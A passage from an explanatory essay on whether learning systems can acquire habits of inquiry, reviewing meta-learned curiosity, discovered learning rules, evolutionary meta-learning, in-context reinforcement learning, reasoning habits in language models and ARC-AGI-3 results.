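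They then tried the best programs on tasks with quite different inputs and controls. Two of these tasks used simulated robots, a four-legged "ant" and a one-legged "hopper", whose lifetimes were 200 times as long as those in the room. The ranges below cover one standard deviation around the average reward.

| Source of the intrinsic reward | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or random numbers | −95 to −40 | 319 to 525 |
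| Programs found by search | 68 to 80 | 589 to 651 |
| Programs published by researchers | 67 to 99 | 628 to 693 |

So the search, starting from one simple room, roughly equalled several years of human work on curiosity. It had a lot of help, because the language already contained the parts people had used to build their own curiosity programs. But the language couldn't express some important ideas, including Oudeyer's reward for learning progress.

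A second search, on a simulated moon landing, looked for the best way to combine the intrinsic reward i with the real reward r at time t in a life of length T. It found

combined reward = [(1 + i − t/T) × i + (t/T) × r] ÷ (1 + i).

With i = 0.1 and r = 1, the value is 0.10 at birth, 0.51 in mid-life and 0.92 at the end. The learner is driven entirely by curiosity at first and almost entirely by results by the end. This pattern is close to Gopnik's account of childhood as a period for exploring. The search produced it without anyone specifying a childhood, although the researchers had made the learner's age available to the search.

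### Discovering the learning rule

Curiosity changes only the reward. Other researchers have searched for the learning rule itself, which Byrnes says a copy of a learner would lack. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes a rule that was trained on toy problems and also worked, to some extent, on Atari games. The rule had developed its own substitute for the estimates of future reward that methods such as the Deep Q network depend on.

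A larger version followed in *Nature*, and *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A "meta-network" replaces the equations that normally determine how a learner changes.

1. The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first learning rule is random too.
2. Many agents play different games. After each stretch of play, the meta-network reads what an agent did, what it predicted and what reward it got, and sets targets for the agent's next actions and predictions.
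3. Each agent changes its weights to move towards its targets.
4. The researchers measure how well the agents now play and calculate how a small change in the meta-network would have made them play better.
5. They make that change and repeat the process.

The agents also make some predictions whose meaning the researchers don't specify, and the meta-network learns how to use them. In the finished rule, these predictions carried information about the future, such as upcoming large rewards and how uncertain the agent's choices would be.

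The researchers trained one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two new families of games. They trained another, Disco103, on all three sets and tested both rules on further games, including Crafter, a survival game, and NetHack, a complicated dungeon game. Oh and colleagues report that the rules beat or rivalled the best existing methods on several hard benchmarks, and that training on more games, and more varied ones, produced better rules. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) likewise describes Disco103 as matching or surpassing human-designed methods on Atari, Crafter and the Procgen games. It also considers how such a rule handles a partner who is learning too, since every change in one player then alters the other's problem.

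Disco103 had more mixed results in an outside test. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), an independent researcher's preprint, compared it with a Deep Q network on six tasks, with five agents for each method. The Deep Q network scored higher on four tasks, including the moon-landing task (188 against 94), while Disco103 did better on Seaquest and much better on Qbert (874 against 409). The agents were small, learned for only 4 million steps and read the Atari console's memory instead of the screen. Those conditions are far from the ones the rule was made for, but the results show that a discovered rule can lose to an old hand-written one when circumstances change.

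Gaspard also reports that Disco57 reached its best form after about 34 billion steps of play, and that Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores. The million childhoods would take some 23,000 times as many steps as Disco57. Researchers have therefore shown that an outer loop can produce a good learning rule, but only at a scale far below the one Dupoux and colleagues have in mind. Researchers also know little about which kind of outer loop is best. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, point out that hardly anyone had compared the alternatives.

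Clune considers the environments the hardest and least studied part, and Gaspard's main experiment concerns them. It used random neural networks, rather than people, to set the physics and rewards of each game. Gaspard kept only games in which a learner could beat simple patterns of action, chose sixteen of these and trained a learning rule on them for 225 million steps. The trained rule did better than its untrained starting point on all 26 test games, including the six that people had designed, though the Deep Q network still outperformed it on most. This is good evidence that training on random games can improve a rule but, with only one training run, weak evidence that it can produce a strong one.

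These results are evidence against the assumption that people would have to write a learner's built-in habits themselves. None of them is a machine that inquires, though, because the discovered rules improve play using rewards that the games supply.

### Letting evolution choose between knowledge and habits

If an outer loop can shape both starting weights and learning rules, researchers could use it to determine what is worth building in. In *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, Grimmer proposes this as a fair way to test the views of empiricists against those of nativists, who think the mind has a lot of innate structure. Ordinary training favours the empiricists because it starts with random weights and uses vast amounts of data.

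Grimmer's example is a species of bird whose young must learn to recognise predators. Each generation meets different predators, and each mistake carries a chance ε of death. If f_n is the probability of a mistake on the nth encounter, then

log of the chance of surviving childhood = sum over n of log(1 − ε × f_n).

Suppose the chance that a mistake is fatal, ε, is 0.2, and each learner has four encounters. A quick learner's chances of making a mistake in successive encounters are 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and a slow learner's are 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Both end up equally skilled, but the quick learner has a 71% chance of surviving all four encounters and the slow learner has a 59% chance. Natural selection therefore favours fast learning as well as good final performance.

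Grimmer then shows that, under simplifying assumptions such as asexual reproduction and little variation within the population, mutation and selection move the average genome φ uphill on this measure:

next φ = φ + σ² × (gradient of log fitness) + noise,

where σ² is the variation in the population. This is gradient training with some randomness added, and σ² acts as the step size. The gradient splits into two sums, one for the effect of the genes on the starting weights and another for their effect on the learning rule. The environment determines which matters more.

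Evolution builds in what stays the same and leaves what varies to learning, as a simple model shows. Suppose an animal has one weight, θ, and its error is the squared distance between θ and the right value, c. It faces the task twice, and in between it learns by moving θ a fraction η of the way towards c. If c is 3 in every generation, evolution can set θ to 3 at birth, and the animal never makes an error or needs to learn. If c is 3 or −3 with equal probability, no starting value suits both. The best genome then starts θ at 0 and sets η to 1, so that the animal makes one error and corrects it completely. By this reasoning, the behaviour of solid objects is a good candidate for innate knowledge, because it has stayed the same throughout the history of life.

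The contest is less neutral than Grimmer's title suggests, because somebody has to choose the architecture, the tasks and how much the tasks vary, and those choices could decide the winner. Grimmer accepts this for the architecture. The argument is also a derivation that has not yet been tested with simulated birds.

Grimmer adds that Sutton's Bitter Lesson counts against standard practice, because an engineer who writes gradient descent by hand relies on human design just as much as one who writes rules of grammar. This comparison goes too far, because gradient descent, unlike a rule of grammar, applies to almost anything, and Sutton explicitly recommends building in general methods of learning. But Grimmer is right that the lesson doesn't count against innate structure that a search has found.

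To gauge how much language was available to evolution, he estimates that a line of parents and children hearing 20,000 words a day for 100,000 years would hear 730 billion words, more than the roughly 300 billion word-pieces used to train GPT-3. Comparing the totals is misleading because training adjusts a language model's weights for every stretch of text, whereas natural selection acts only through who survives and has children, and 100,000 years holds about 4,000 generations.

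Grimmer's proposed experiment is better. He would apply the BabyLM Challenge's limit on language data only to the inner loop and let an outer loop evolve the learner on as much data as it needed. He would then test the learner on a language that was new to it. If it learned that language as quickly as a child does, researchers could examine its starting weights and learning rule to see whether evolution had built in grammar, habits or both.

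### Whether this is still deep learning alone

Each of these designs goes beyond prediction alone, because it includes learning from reward or from survival. Whether a design counts as gradient training alone depends on where its built-in part came from.

| Design | Built in at birth | What put it there | Gradient training alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems A, B and M, with M written by hand | Control policy | Programmers | No |
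| Systems A, B and M, with an outer loop | Control policy and starting weights | Simulated evolution | Only if the outer loop uses gradients |
| Alet and colleagues' curiosity programs | Intrinsic reward | Search through programs | No |
| Oh and colleagues' Disco rules | Learning rule | Gradients | Yes |
| Grimmer's birds | Starting weights and learning rule | Simulated evolution, treated as gradient ascent | Yes |

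The "no" answers are narrow, because the learners in those rows still consist of neural networks that learn by gradients. If "deep learning" covers any system of that kind, all five count. If it means only a network that starts from random weights and a standard learning rule, none of them do, including the Disco rules, which reached their final form through gradients alone.

A machine could therefore have innate habits and still be a product of deep learning. On this view, the remaining disagreement is over whether the habits require an outer loop of lifetimes or could come from a single long course of training.

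## Whether training can install the habits of a learner

If a single course of training can give a network the habits of a learner, nobody has to build them in or simulate a million childhoods. The slot-machine network learned one such habit, trying both machines before settling on the better one, but it only ever had to play slot machines. Researchers have since tried to train richer habits using records of other programs learning, demonstrations by an expert experimenter, thousands of small puzzles, and rewards for correct answers. Most of these experiments worked to some extent, but they differed a good deal in how far the habit carried over to anything new.

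### Records of a learner at work

Byrnes argues that a network with fixed weights can't copy a learner's ability to learn. A group at DeepMind had already claimed to do this on a small scale. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, describe a method with three stages:

1. An ordinary reinforcement learning program learns a task from scratch, and the researchers save everything it saw, did and earned, from its first clumsy attempts to its last good ones. They repeat this for thousands of tasks.
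2. A transformer learns to predict each action in these histories from what came before it.
3. The researchers freeze the transformer's weights and give it a new task. Its context window now fills up with its own attempts.

The training error is the usual one for imitation, added up over all tasks and moments:

error = −sum of log P(a_t | h_(t−1), o_t),

where a_t is the action the program took at time t, o_t is what it saw then, and h_(t−1) is its history up to that point. The history has to cover several attempts. Since the program gets better over time, a transformer that predicts it accurately should learn to choose slightly better actions than the ones in its context.

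In the simplest test, called Dark Room, one square of a 9 × 9 grid gave a reward, and the agent had 20 steps per attempt to find it. The agent received its own position as input but not the location of the reward. In a harder room, it had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. This made 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible tasks, and the transformer had been trained on fewer than 2,000 of them. A third test used images from a three-dimensional pool with a hidden platform. In all three tests, the frozen transformer improved from one attempt to the next. A second transformer, trained to copy only expert play, mostly did not improve.

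The transformer also needed fewer steps than the program it had copied, although it ended up slightly worse. It was faster because the original program ran many copies of itself in parallel and pooled their experience, so the history of any one copy showed faster progress than that copy could have made alone. In another version, Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth attempt from a history, so the progress the transformer was trained on appeared ten times as fast.

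*Caution when interpreting Deepmind's In-context RL paper* makes the more serious criticism that a short rule is enough to do well in Dark Room, because its 81 tasks differ only in where the reward is. The rule is to go back to the place where an earlier attempt ended in a reward, and otherwise wander about. A transformer that had copied only experts couldn't learn this rule, because its data contained no failed attempts and so no reason to change course. According to the essay, there would be strong evidence of a general learning algorithm if a transformer trained on Dark Room could go on to learn a task with keys and locked boxes.

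Byrnes makes a different objection, that the student never finds a strategy its teacher lacked. He imagines that you watch a friend take an hour and twenty tries to beat a video game boss, mostly because the friend has to find its weak point. You then beat it on your second try. Watching has taught you how to beat the boss but not how to learn. To tell the two apart, he proposes to stop recording the teacher well before it has finished improving, train the student on that part alone, and see whether the student keeps improving as the teacher would have. He thinks this test would be easy and finds it suspicious that papers in the field don't report it.

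The best evidence on the other side comes from a test with ten slot machines, where the transformer copied an old algorithm known as UCB. In a common version of UCB, each machine gets a score,

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t ÷ n),

where t is the total number of pulls and n is the number on that machine. Suppose that after 20 pulls, one machine has paid 0.6 on average over ten pulls, and another has paid 0.3 over two. Their scores are 0.6 + 0.77 = 1.37 and 0.3 + 1.73 = 2.03, so the algorithm tries the second again, because it knows so little about it. During training, the rewards were under odd-numbered machines 95% of the time. In the test they were under even-numbered ones 95% of the time, and the transformer still did nearly as well as UCB itself. It had evidently learned a way of exploring that didn't depend on where rewards usually turned up.

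One of Byrnes's readers reports a similar result with a small recurrent network. After training to copy UCB over runs of 50 pulls, the network kept learning sensibly up to the hundredth pull. This is close to the test Byrnes asked for, but UCB needs only a running count and an average for each machine. Copying it is very different from copying a learner that builds new concepts on old ones, which Byrnes says can't be done.

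Researchers disagree about how to interpret such results. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that some frozen networks get better at tasks unlike their training tasks as their context grows, and concludes that these networks must be running some kind of reinforcement learning internally. Byrnes says nobody has demonstrated this in any sense that matters. The tests have not become much broader since. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) uses a 10 × 10 version of Dark Room, with 80 goal squares for training and the other 20 as its "unseen tasks". *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) applies the method to recurrent networks, which don't have the transformer's limit on serial steps.

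The program OmniRL is a better test, because it trains on randomly generated tasks and is then evaluated on standard tasks that were not in its training. According to the reader who brought it to Byrnes's attention, it learns these tasks, but no better than a decent reinforcement learner trained on each one separately, and it can only handle tasks with a fixed list of possible observations and actions. If that is right, a frozen network can have a transferable habit of learning from trial and error, though a weak one.

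### Copying an experimenter

A habit of inquiry involves more than trial and error. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues asked whether a network could learn to run experiments by watching somebody else run them. They compared this to becoming a scientist by reading a textbook about past experiments.

Their simplest world has five variables, A to E, and a new set of causal links in every episode. An expert program first sets each variable in turn and watches what happens to the others:

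do(A = a), do(B = b), do(C = c), do(D = d), do(E = e).

Here "do" means setting the variable directly rather than waiting for it to take that value by itself. The expert then gets a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and uses what it has found out to pursue it. A network learned to predict the expert's actions without acting itself or receiving any reward.

In the training data, D never affected E, even indirectly, though the two might rise and fall together because something else affected both. In the test, D was the strongest influence on E. A network that had only memorised which variables mattered in training would not have set D to raise E. This network ran the experiments, which showed that D affected E, and then set D when the goal was to raise E. It earned close to the best possible reward. Lampinen and colleagues also found that its choices matched the expert's more closely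 than they matched those of four simpler strategies, such as repeating whichever earlier action had produced the highest value.

A second version had ten variables, but only five mattered in each episode, and a cue marked which five. The network learned to experiment on those and ignore the rest, even when the cue marked a set of variables that its training had included no examples of experiments on.

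This is a stronger result than Dark Room, because the network had to discover a kind of causal link that was absent from its training data. But it never had to decide which experiments were worth doing. The expert tried every relevant variable once, in a set order, and a cue showed which variables were relevant. The preschoolers who pulled a pair of beads apart to test them one at a time had no such cue. The network learned to carry out a series of experiments and use the results, which is an important part of empirical inquiry but not the hardest.

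Explanations in words helped agents learn to experiment. In another set of tasks, an agent saw objects that differed in colour, shape and texture, and got a reward for picking the odd one out on the feature that counted in that trial. It could first use a magic wand to change an object and test its guess about which feature counted. Agents learned to do this much more readily when they also had to predict explanations, such as a sentence saying that shape was the right feature and this object was uniquely square. Lampinen and colleagues then gave a text version of the task to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict the next word. Its prompt held four worked examples in which the feature that counted was always one of the same two, such as colour or shape. Chinchilla could then handle cases where the third feature counted, but only if the examples included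 explanations or reasoning.

The results weaken the argument that human text records the products of inquiry and leaves out the process. A scientific paper describes what somebody did to the world and what followed, and Lampinen and colleagues point out that this is still evidence from an intervention, even for a reader who took no part in it. They offer this to qualify the computer scientist Judea Pearl's argument that a system trained only to fit data can't get beyond correlation. Their answer depends on the learner being able to intervene when it is in use. They also expect active practice to work better than watching. Their causal systems were small and contained no loops.

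### Practice with unfamiliar rules

Critics have complained since the 1980s that neural networks don't combine ideas systematically. A person who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice" and "dax slowly". In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tried to train this ability into an ordinary transformer. Each training puzzle gave a few examples of an invented language and then asked a question in it. For instance, in one puzzle "dax" might stand for a red circle and "fep" for doing something three times, so "dax fep" would mean three red circles. In the next puzzle the same words meant something else. Memorising meanings therefore didn't help, and the network could improve only by getting better at working out the rules from the examples.

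On new puzzles of this type, the network did about as well as people and made some of the same mistakes, partly because the researchers had included typical human mistakes in its training. So a standard network can learn to be systematic if it is trained on tasks that require it. But in a related test, the network failed completely when the right answer was longer than any it had trained on, a change that would not trouble a person who understood the rule. Kazuki Irie and Lake (2025) have since extended the argument to other classic criticisms of networks, including that they forget and learn slowly. They think earlier training neither rewarded networks for acquiring the missing abilities nor let them practise, and that meta-learning does both.

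Social learning has gone less well. For *The SocialAI School* (2023), Kovač, Portelas and colleagues built small grid worlds based on experiments with children. In each world, an agent gets a reward for reaching a hidden apple, usually with help from a scripted companion. The researchers include Oudeyer, whose work on curiosity supports much of the case for innate habits.

In one experiment, a companion pointed at the correct one of two objects. Agents practised with five kinds of object, such as boxes and levers, and separately learned to open a single door with no companion present. They succeeded 95.2% of the time on the practice tasks. When the companion then pointed at one of two doors, they succeeded 45.2% of the time, no better than guessing. They could use doors and respond to pointing at boxes, but they had not learned what pointing means in general.

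A second experiment copied one in which children, but not apes, learned a partner's role faster after playing their own. In the agents' version, one partner pushed a marble across the room and the other pushed it into a machine that released apples. Agents that had practised the second role with a partner then learned the first slightly more slowly than agents that had practised alone, apparently because they had got used to waiting. Practising both roles in six other joint tasks removed this disadvantage but gave no advantage.

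A third experiment tested whether agents could learn by imitation. A companion demonstrated how to use an object, and the agent had to do the same within that episode, without any change to its weights. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not produce agents that could do this with completely new objects. The failure probably reflects the small agents and the few kinds of object they practised with, rather than a general limit on learning imitation from reward. Such a limit would support building the habit in, but Kovač and colleagues cite an earlier DeepMind project, by Avishkar Bhoopchand and colleagues, whose agents did imitate an expert within an episode in complex three-dimensional worlds.

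Kovač and colleagues also tested language models. GPT-4 chose the right box in 15 of 20 trials when its examples involved boxes and a companion who named a colour. It succeeded in 11 of 20 when the examples of the companion's help involved other objects. That looks like the same failure to generalise, but with 20 trials a gap of four could easily be due to chance, and GPT-4 had to pick each move without any reasoning. These results don't support conclusions about the models of 2026.

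Lampinen's network met a new set of causal links in every episode, whereas the SocialAI agents saw pointing with only five kinds of object. This difference in variety is the most likely explanation for their different results, although one study also used imitation and the other reward. Gibson and colleagues' small transformers likewise settled on a general method only when there were many rules to learn. If variety is the explanation, a designer who wants a general habit has to supply a very wide range of situations that call for it.

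Help from others also made a difference. In one SocialAI task, agents had to make eye contact, ask for help and then follow hints such as "hot" and "cold". Agents that trained only on the full task never solved it, but those that began with easier versions, where the companion fetched the apple or didn't insist on being asked, did. They solved it sooner when the steps were more gradual. Parents similarly help less as a child becomes more capable.

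### Habits that make reinforcement work

Language models offer another way to study the question because they already have some habits before reinforcement learning. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) began by giving identical reinforcement learning to two small models of about the same size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. The models trained on Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

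Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in what the models wrote:

- Verification, or checking a result ("8 × 35 is 280, which is too high").
- Backtracking, or giving up on an approach that isn't working.
- Subgoal setting, or aiming first for some intermediate result.
- Backward chaining, or working back from the target to the numbers.

Qwen already did all four much more often than Llama before the reinforcement began. A much larger Llama model, with 70 billion weights, did more of them than the small Llama, but still seldom backtracked.

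The researchers then tried to give Llama the habits. They had another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write solutions to Countdown puzzles that displayed particular habits, and trained Llama briefly on these before starting reinforcement learning. This priming experiment is convincing because of its controls.

| What Llama copied before reinforcement | Result after reinforcement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 30% |
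| Empty reasoning, or filler of the same length as real reasoning | About 30 to 35% |
| Solutions with backtracking, alone or with other habits | Large improvement, comparable to Qwen |
| Solutions with all four habits but only wrong answers | The same as with correct solutions |

The filler condition shows that Llama didn't improve merely because it had more room to write. The result from training on wrong answers is more surprising. A solution in that set might try a product, notice that it is too high, go back, try something else and still finish on the wrong number. Copying it can teach a model to check its work and go back, though not which sums are right. The reinforcement that follows rewards the attempts in which checking and going back lead to the target.

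This happens because reinforcement can strengthen only what the model already does sometimes. In these experiments the model made four attempts at each puzzle. If it backtracks in one attempt out of a thousand, the chance that at least one of the four includes backtracking is 1 − 0.999^4, or 0.4%. If it backtracks in one out of ten, the chance is 34%, so training has regular opportunities to reinforce backtracking when it helps.

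After Llama had copied all four habits, reinforcement strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened the other two. That suits Countdown, but a different task might favour different habits, so these four shouldn't be treated as the basic set. Qwen lost its habits after it had copied empty reasoning.

Priming a model on Countdown solutions is rather close to training it on the test. To avoid this, Gandhi and colleagues sorted mathematical web pages by whether they contained the habits, rewrote both groups in the same question-and-answer format, and trained Llama further on one group or the other. Each set came to 8.3 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After reinforcement on Countdown, the version trained on pages rich in the habits matched Qwen, while the other improved little. So a model learned checking and backtracking from ordinary mathematical writing and used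 them in a number game. The habits were rare in the unsorted pages, which supports the claim that text contains little of the process of inquiry. But a small amount of the right text was enough, which counts against the claim that a network can't learn the process from text.

Gandhi and colleagues studied two small models playing one game, and judged habits by the text the models produced. Late in its training, Qwen stopped writing out its checks and tried one combination after another until it reached the target, so a count of phrases such as "let's verify" would have missed what it was doing. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) nevertheless uses the four categories as a baseline for telling models apart by their reasoning, and *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) uses them to label the steps of a newer model trained with reinforcement learning. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) calls it debatable whether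 such text is even meant to resemble human thinking.

### Creating habits or selecting them

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in January 2025 that its model R1-Zero had developed habits of this kind without priming. The company took a large model that had learned to predict text and trained it by reinforcement on problems with checkable answers, without first showing it worked examples of long reasoning. As training went on, the model wrote more, went back over its steps and tried other approaches. In one famous passage, it stopped to reconsider an equation.

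Reward alone probably didn't create the habit of self-checking, because the model had already been trained on a great deal of human writing in which people check their work. *There May Not Be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, a pilot study by Zichen Liu and colleagues, found self-reflection in several base models before any reinforcement, though it was often superficial and didn't reliably lead to better answers. DeepSeek's result therefore fits Gandhi's account quite well, since reinforcement made a rare habit common and linked it to correct answers.

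Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) took the argument further, in a paper whose title asks whether reinforcement learning really gives language models reasoning ability beyond the base model. They compared models before and after reinforcement by letting each try the same problem many times. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

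pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves one of them 90% of the time and the other never. With one try at each problem, the average score rises from 5% to 45%. With a hundred tries, the base model has a 99.4% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model still solves only one. Yue and colleagues found this pattern on a range of benchmarks, with the trained models ahead on one try and the base models overtaking them as the number of tries grew. They concluded that this kind of training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and can narrow the range of problems it can solve.

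There are two good replies. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) object that a base model given many tries can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, for example, a thousand random guesses will include it 63% of the time. When Wen and colleagues also required the reasoning to be right, the models trained by reinforcement kept their lead. Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual, and on more varied tasks. They reported that it solved some problems on which the base model failed every time.

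Even a thousand failures by the base model don't prove that the ability was new, because a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 tries will fail a thousand times in a row about nine times out of ten. For the ability itself, this hardly matters. A person who manages a proof once in 10,000 tries can't do it in any useful sense, and training that raises their success rate to nine in ten has given them the ability. Whether training creates something new matters more for the origin of habits. Reinforcement on a language model can select from a large stock of human habits, and nobody has shown that it would produce checking and backtracking in a model whose training text contained neither. Gandhi and colleagues came closest to testing this with Llama, which did little checking or backtracking before reinforcement and still did little afterward.

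### Writing lessons into the weights

Most of these habits operate while the weights stay fixed. Continual learning also requires a habit of storing what the system has learned. Sakana AI, whose work one of Byrnes's readers cited, calls its approach Doc-to-LoRA.

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is an established method of changing a large model cheaply. The model's weights sit in large tables of numbers. Instead of changing a table W directly, LoRA leaves it alone and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

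new W = W + B × A.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, one for every 256 in W. Normally a developer finds B and A by taking many gradient steps on new material. Sakana instead trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, to produce B and A directly from a document. Training the hypernetwork takes a long time, but storing a document afterward takes moments.

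In meta-learning terms, the outer loop has produced a learned way of writing to memory. This answers the complaint that language models forget what they read. Byrnes liked the idea but didn't count it as continual learning in his sense, and he has a point. Transferring a model's reading of a document into its weights can preserve what the model understood, but it doesn't make the model understand more. The important test is whether the stored material helps the model understand the next document, and whether that document in turn helps it understand the one after.

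One of his readers went further and suggested training a hypernetwork on the weight changes of thousands of real learners, such as Deep Q networks playing many games, and then having it apply similar changes over and over. This would be algorithm distillation with weights that change, so it would avoid Byrnes's objection to frozen networks. It would be another way to learn a learning rule like Disco57, and it would raise the same question of how well the rule works on tasks that the original learners weren't trained on.

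In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT trained something closer to a habit of study. Their model reads new material and writes its own notes to train on, such as implications or rephrased facts. It then updates its weights on the notes and takes a test without the original text. The model is rewarded for notes that improve its score, so it gradually learns to write notes that help it learn, without being told what good notes look like. But its scores on earlier material fell as it added more, so the training had not taught it to avoid forgetting.

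Another, simpler obstacle may be the training data. The long documents that language models train on are mostly books, reports and collections of shorter texts, and hardly any follow one learner through months of failure, correction and improvement. If a network learns whatever it needs to fit its data, it can fit these documents without learning continually. A developer could collect better data, reward models for learning over very long tasks, or build the tendency into the design. The first two options are expensive, so the third revives the proposal for innate habits as a way to save money, even if they aren't necessary.

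### How far the habits travel

| Habit | How the network got it | Furthest it carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring, then returning to what paid | Copying learning histories | New goals in the same kind of room; slot machines with reversed odds |
| Experimenting before pursuing a goal | Copying an expert | Causal links and sets of variables absent from training |
| Working out the rules of a new language | Many small puzzles | New puzzles, but not longer answers |
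| Checking and backtracking | Reading mathematics, then reward | From web pages to a number game |
| Following a companion's pointing | Reward | Not to a new kind of object |
| Writing useful study notes | Reward for what the notes taught | New passages, with forgetting |

The evidence that training can install the candidate meta-behaviours is uneven. Training has installed a form of intervening, and checking one's work is a form of noticing contradiction. Lampinen's agents benefited from explanations but were given them, so they didn't learn to seek them. None of these studies tested whether a network would learn to distrust a companion that kept pointing the wrong way. In a further SocialAI experiment, though, the agents did not distinguish helpful cues from misleading ones well enough to solve the task. None of the studies trained a network to attend to surprise, the habit for which there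 is the strongest case for being innate in infants.

The successes refute the strong version of the argument from innateness, which holds that no ordinary training could give a network habits of inquiry. In each case the network began with little or none of the habit and gained it through gradient-based training. The successes give less support to the idea that a network could acquire such habits from nothing. Laskin's transformer copied a working learning algorithm, Lampinen's copied an expert that somebody had programmed to experiment, and Llama copied people who check their sums. This doesn't handicap a system that starts from human text, because the text already contains the habits. A learner like Silver's, which would have no human data, would have to learn them from reward or get them from its designers.

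The larger gap is in transfer. A child who learns that she can tell whether a toy is solid by banging it will soon bang other things too. In these experiments, the habit usually stayed within the family of tasks that had produced it, and the broadest transfer was from written mathematics to arithmetic puzzles. A general learner needs habits of inquiry that work on tasks it wasn't prepared for. Experiments with small models in grid worlds and number games can't show whether training at the scale of 2026 produces such habits.

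## Whether present systems inquire

To test whether the strongest systems of 2026 can inquire, researchers have to give them something to find out that is absent from the prompt and, as far as anyone can tell, from the training data. ARC-AGI-3 is the best-known attempt to do this.

### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts, and the player isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. A language model receives the grid as text, with a short instruction saying that it is playing a game and its goal is to win. It has to discover the rest by trying things.

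*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games kept unfamiliar by leaving out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". The games still assume core knowledge: that objects last, can be inside other objects, fall and bounce, and in some cases pursue goals. The benchmark therefore tests how well a system explores when it already has such knowledge, wherever it came from. It can't show how far habits of inquiry would get a learner that had nothing else.

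The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on how it selected them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered it for inclusion only if at least two of them completed every level, so a typical person might well fail a particular game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones.

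The score depends on how many actions a player takes. For each level,

score = (actions a person needs ÷ actions the model took)²,

with a cap slightly above the human level. If people need 20 actions and the model takes 40, it gets 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15, so a model that kept up with people for three levels and then got stuck would score 6/15, or 40%. Testers stop a model once it has used five times as many actions as people need. A model that finished every level as slowly as they allow would score only 4%.

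The benchmark counts only actions in the game. A model can think for any length of time before each move, and its years' worth of training does not count against it. Chollet's formula puts all experience in the denominator, but this benchmark measures only the experience a system gains while playing.

In the summer of 2025, the foundation ran a contest on an early version. The winner, StochasticGoose, was a small network that learned by reinforcement which actions would change the screen. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The foundation describes it as an informed search that relied on chance to find a winning combination, so it didn't understand the games in any deep sense. But it had a built-in version of one candidate meta-behaviour, acting to see what happens. When the full benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The scores aren't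 directly comparable because the games were different, but training on a wide range of text had evidently not taught these models to explore.

### How the models went wrong

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays by two models from the spring of 2026, which scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the benchmark. The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never worked out that it could copy the target pattern by rotating the container and then pouring.

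The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout and used its moves to test ideas that made sense only in Breakout. Sometimes winning a level reinforced a false belief. Opus finished the first level of another game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. That level could be won despite the mistake, but the next required the player to push shapes into matching places, and Opus kept a version of its theory until the end.

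Opus tended to settle quickly on a theory and act on it with confidence, while GPT-5.5 often stated the right idea but then considered Tetris, Frogger and Pong without committing to any of them. Both models could produce hypotheses, but they mostly failed to choose moves whose results would show whether a hypothesis was true.

This evidence has some weaknesses. Other language models read the logs first, though people checked the findings. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the ordinary test, so the analysts used separate runs in which they asked it to describe what it was doing.

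### Two scores for one model

In July 2026 OpenAI suggested that part of the problem was memory. ARC Prize ran GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's latest model, through a harness, which is software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol received its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 grids would fit, and a late level can take a person 50 moves.

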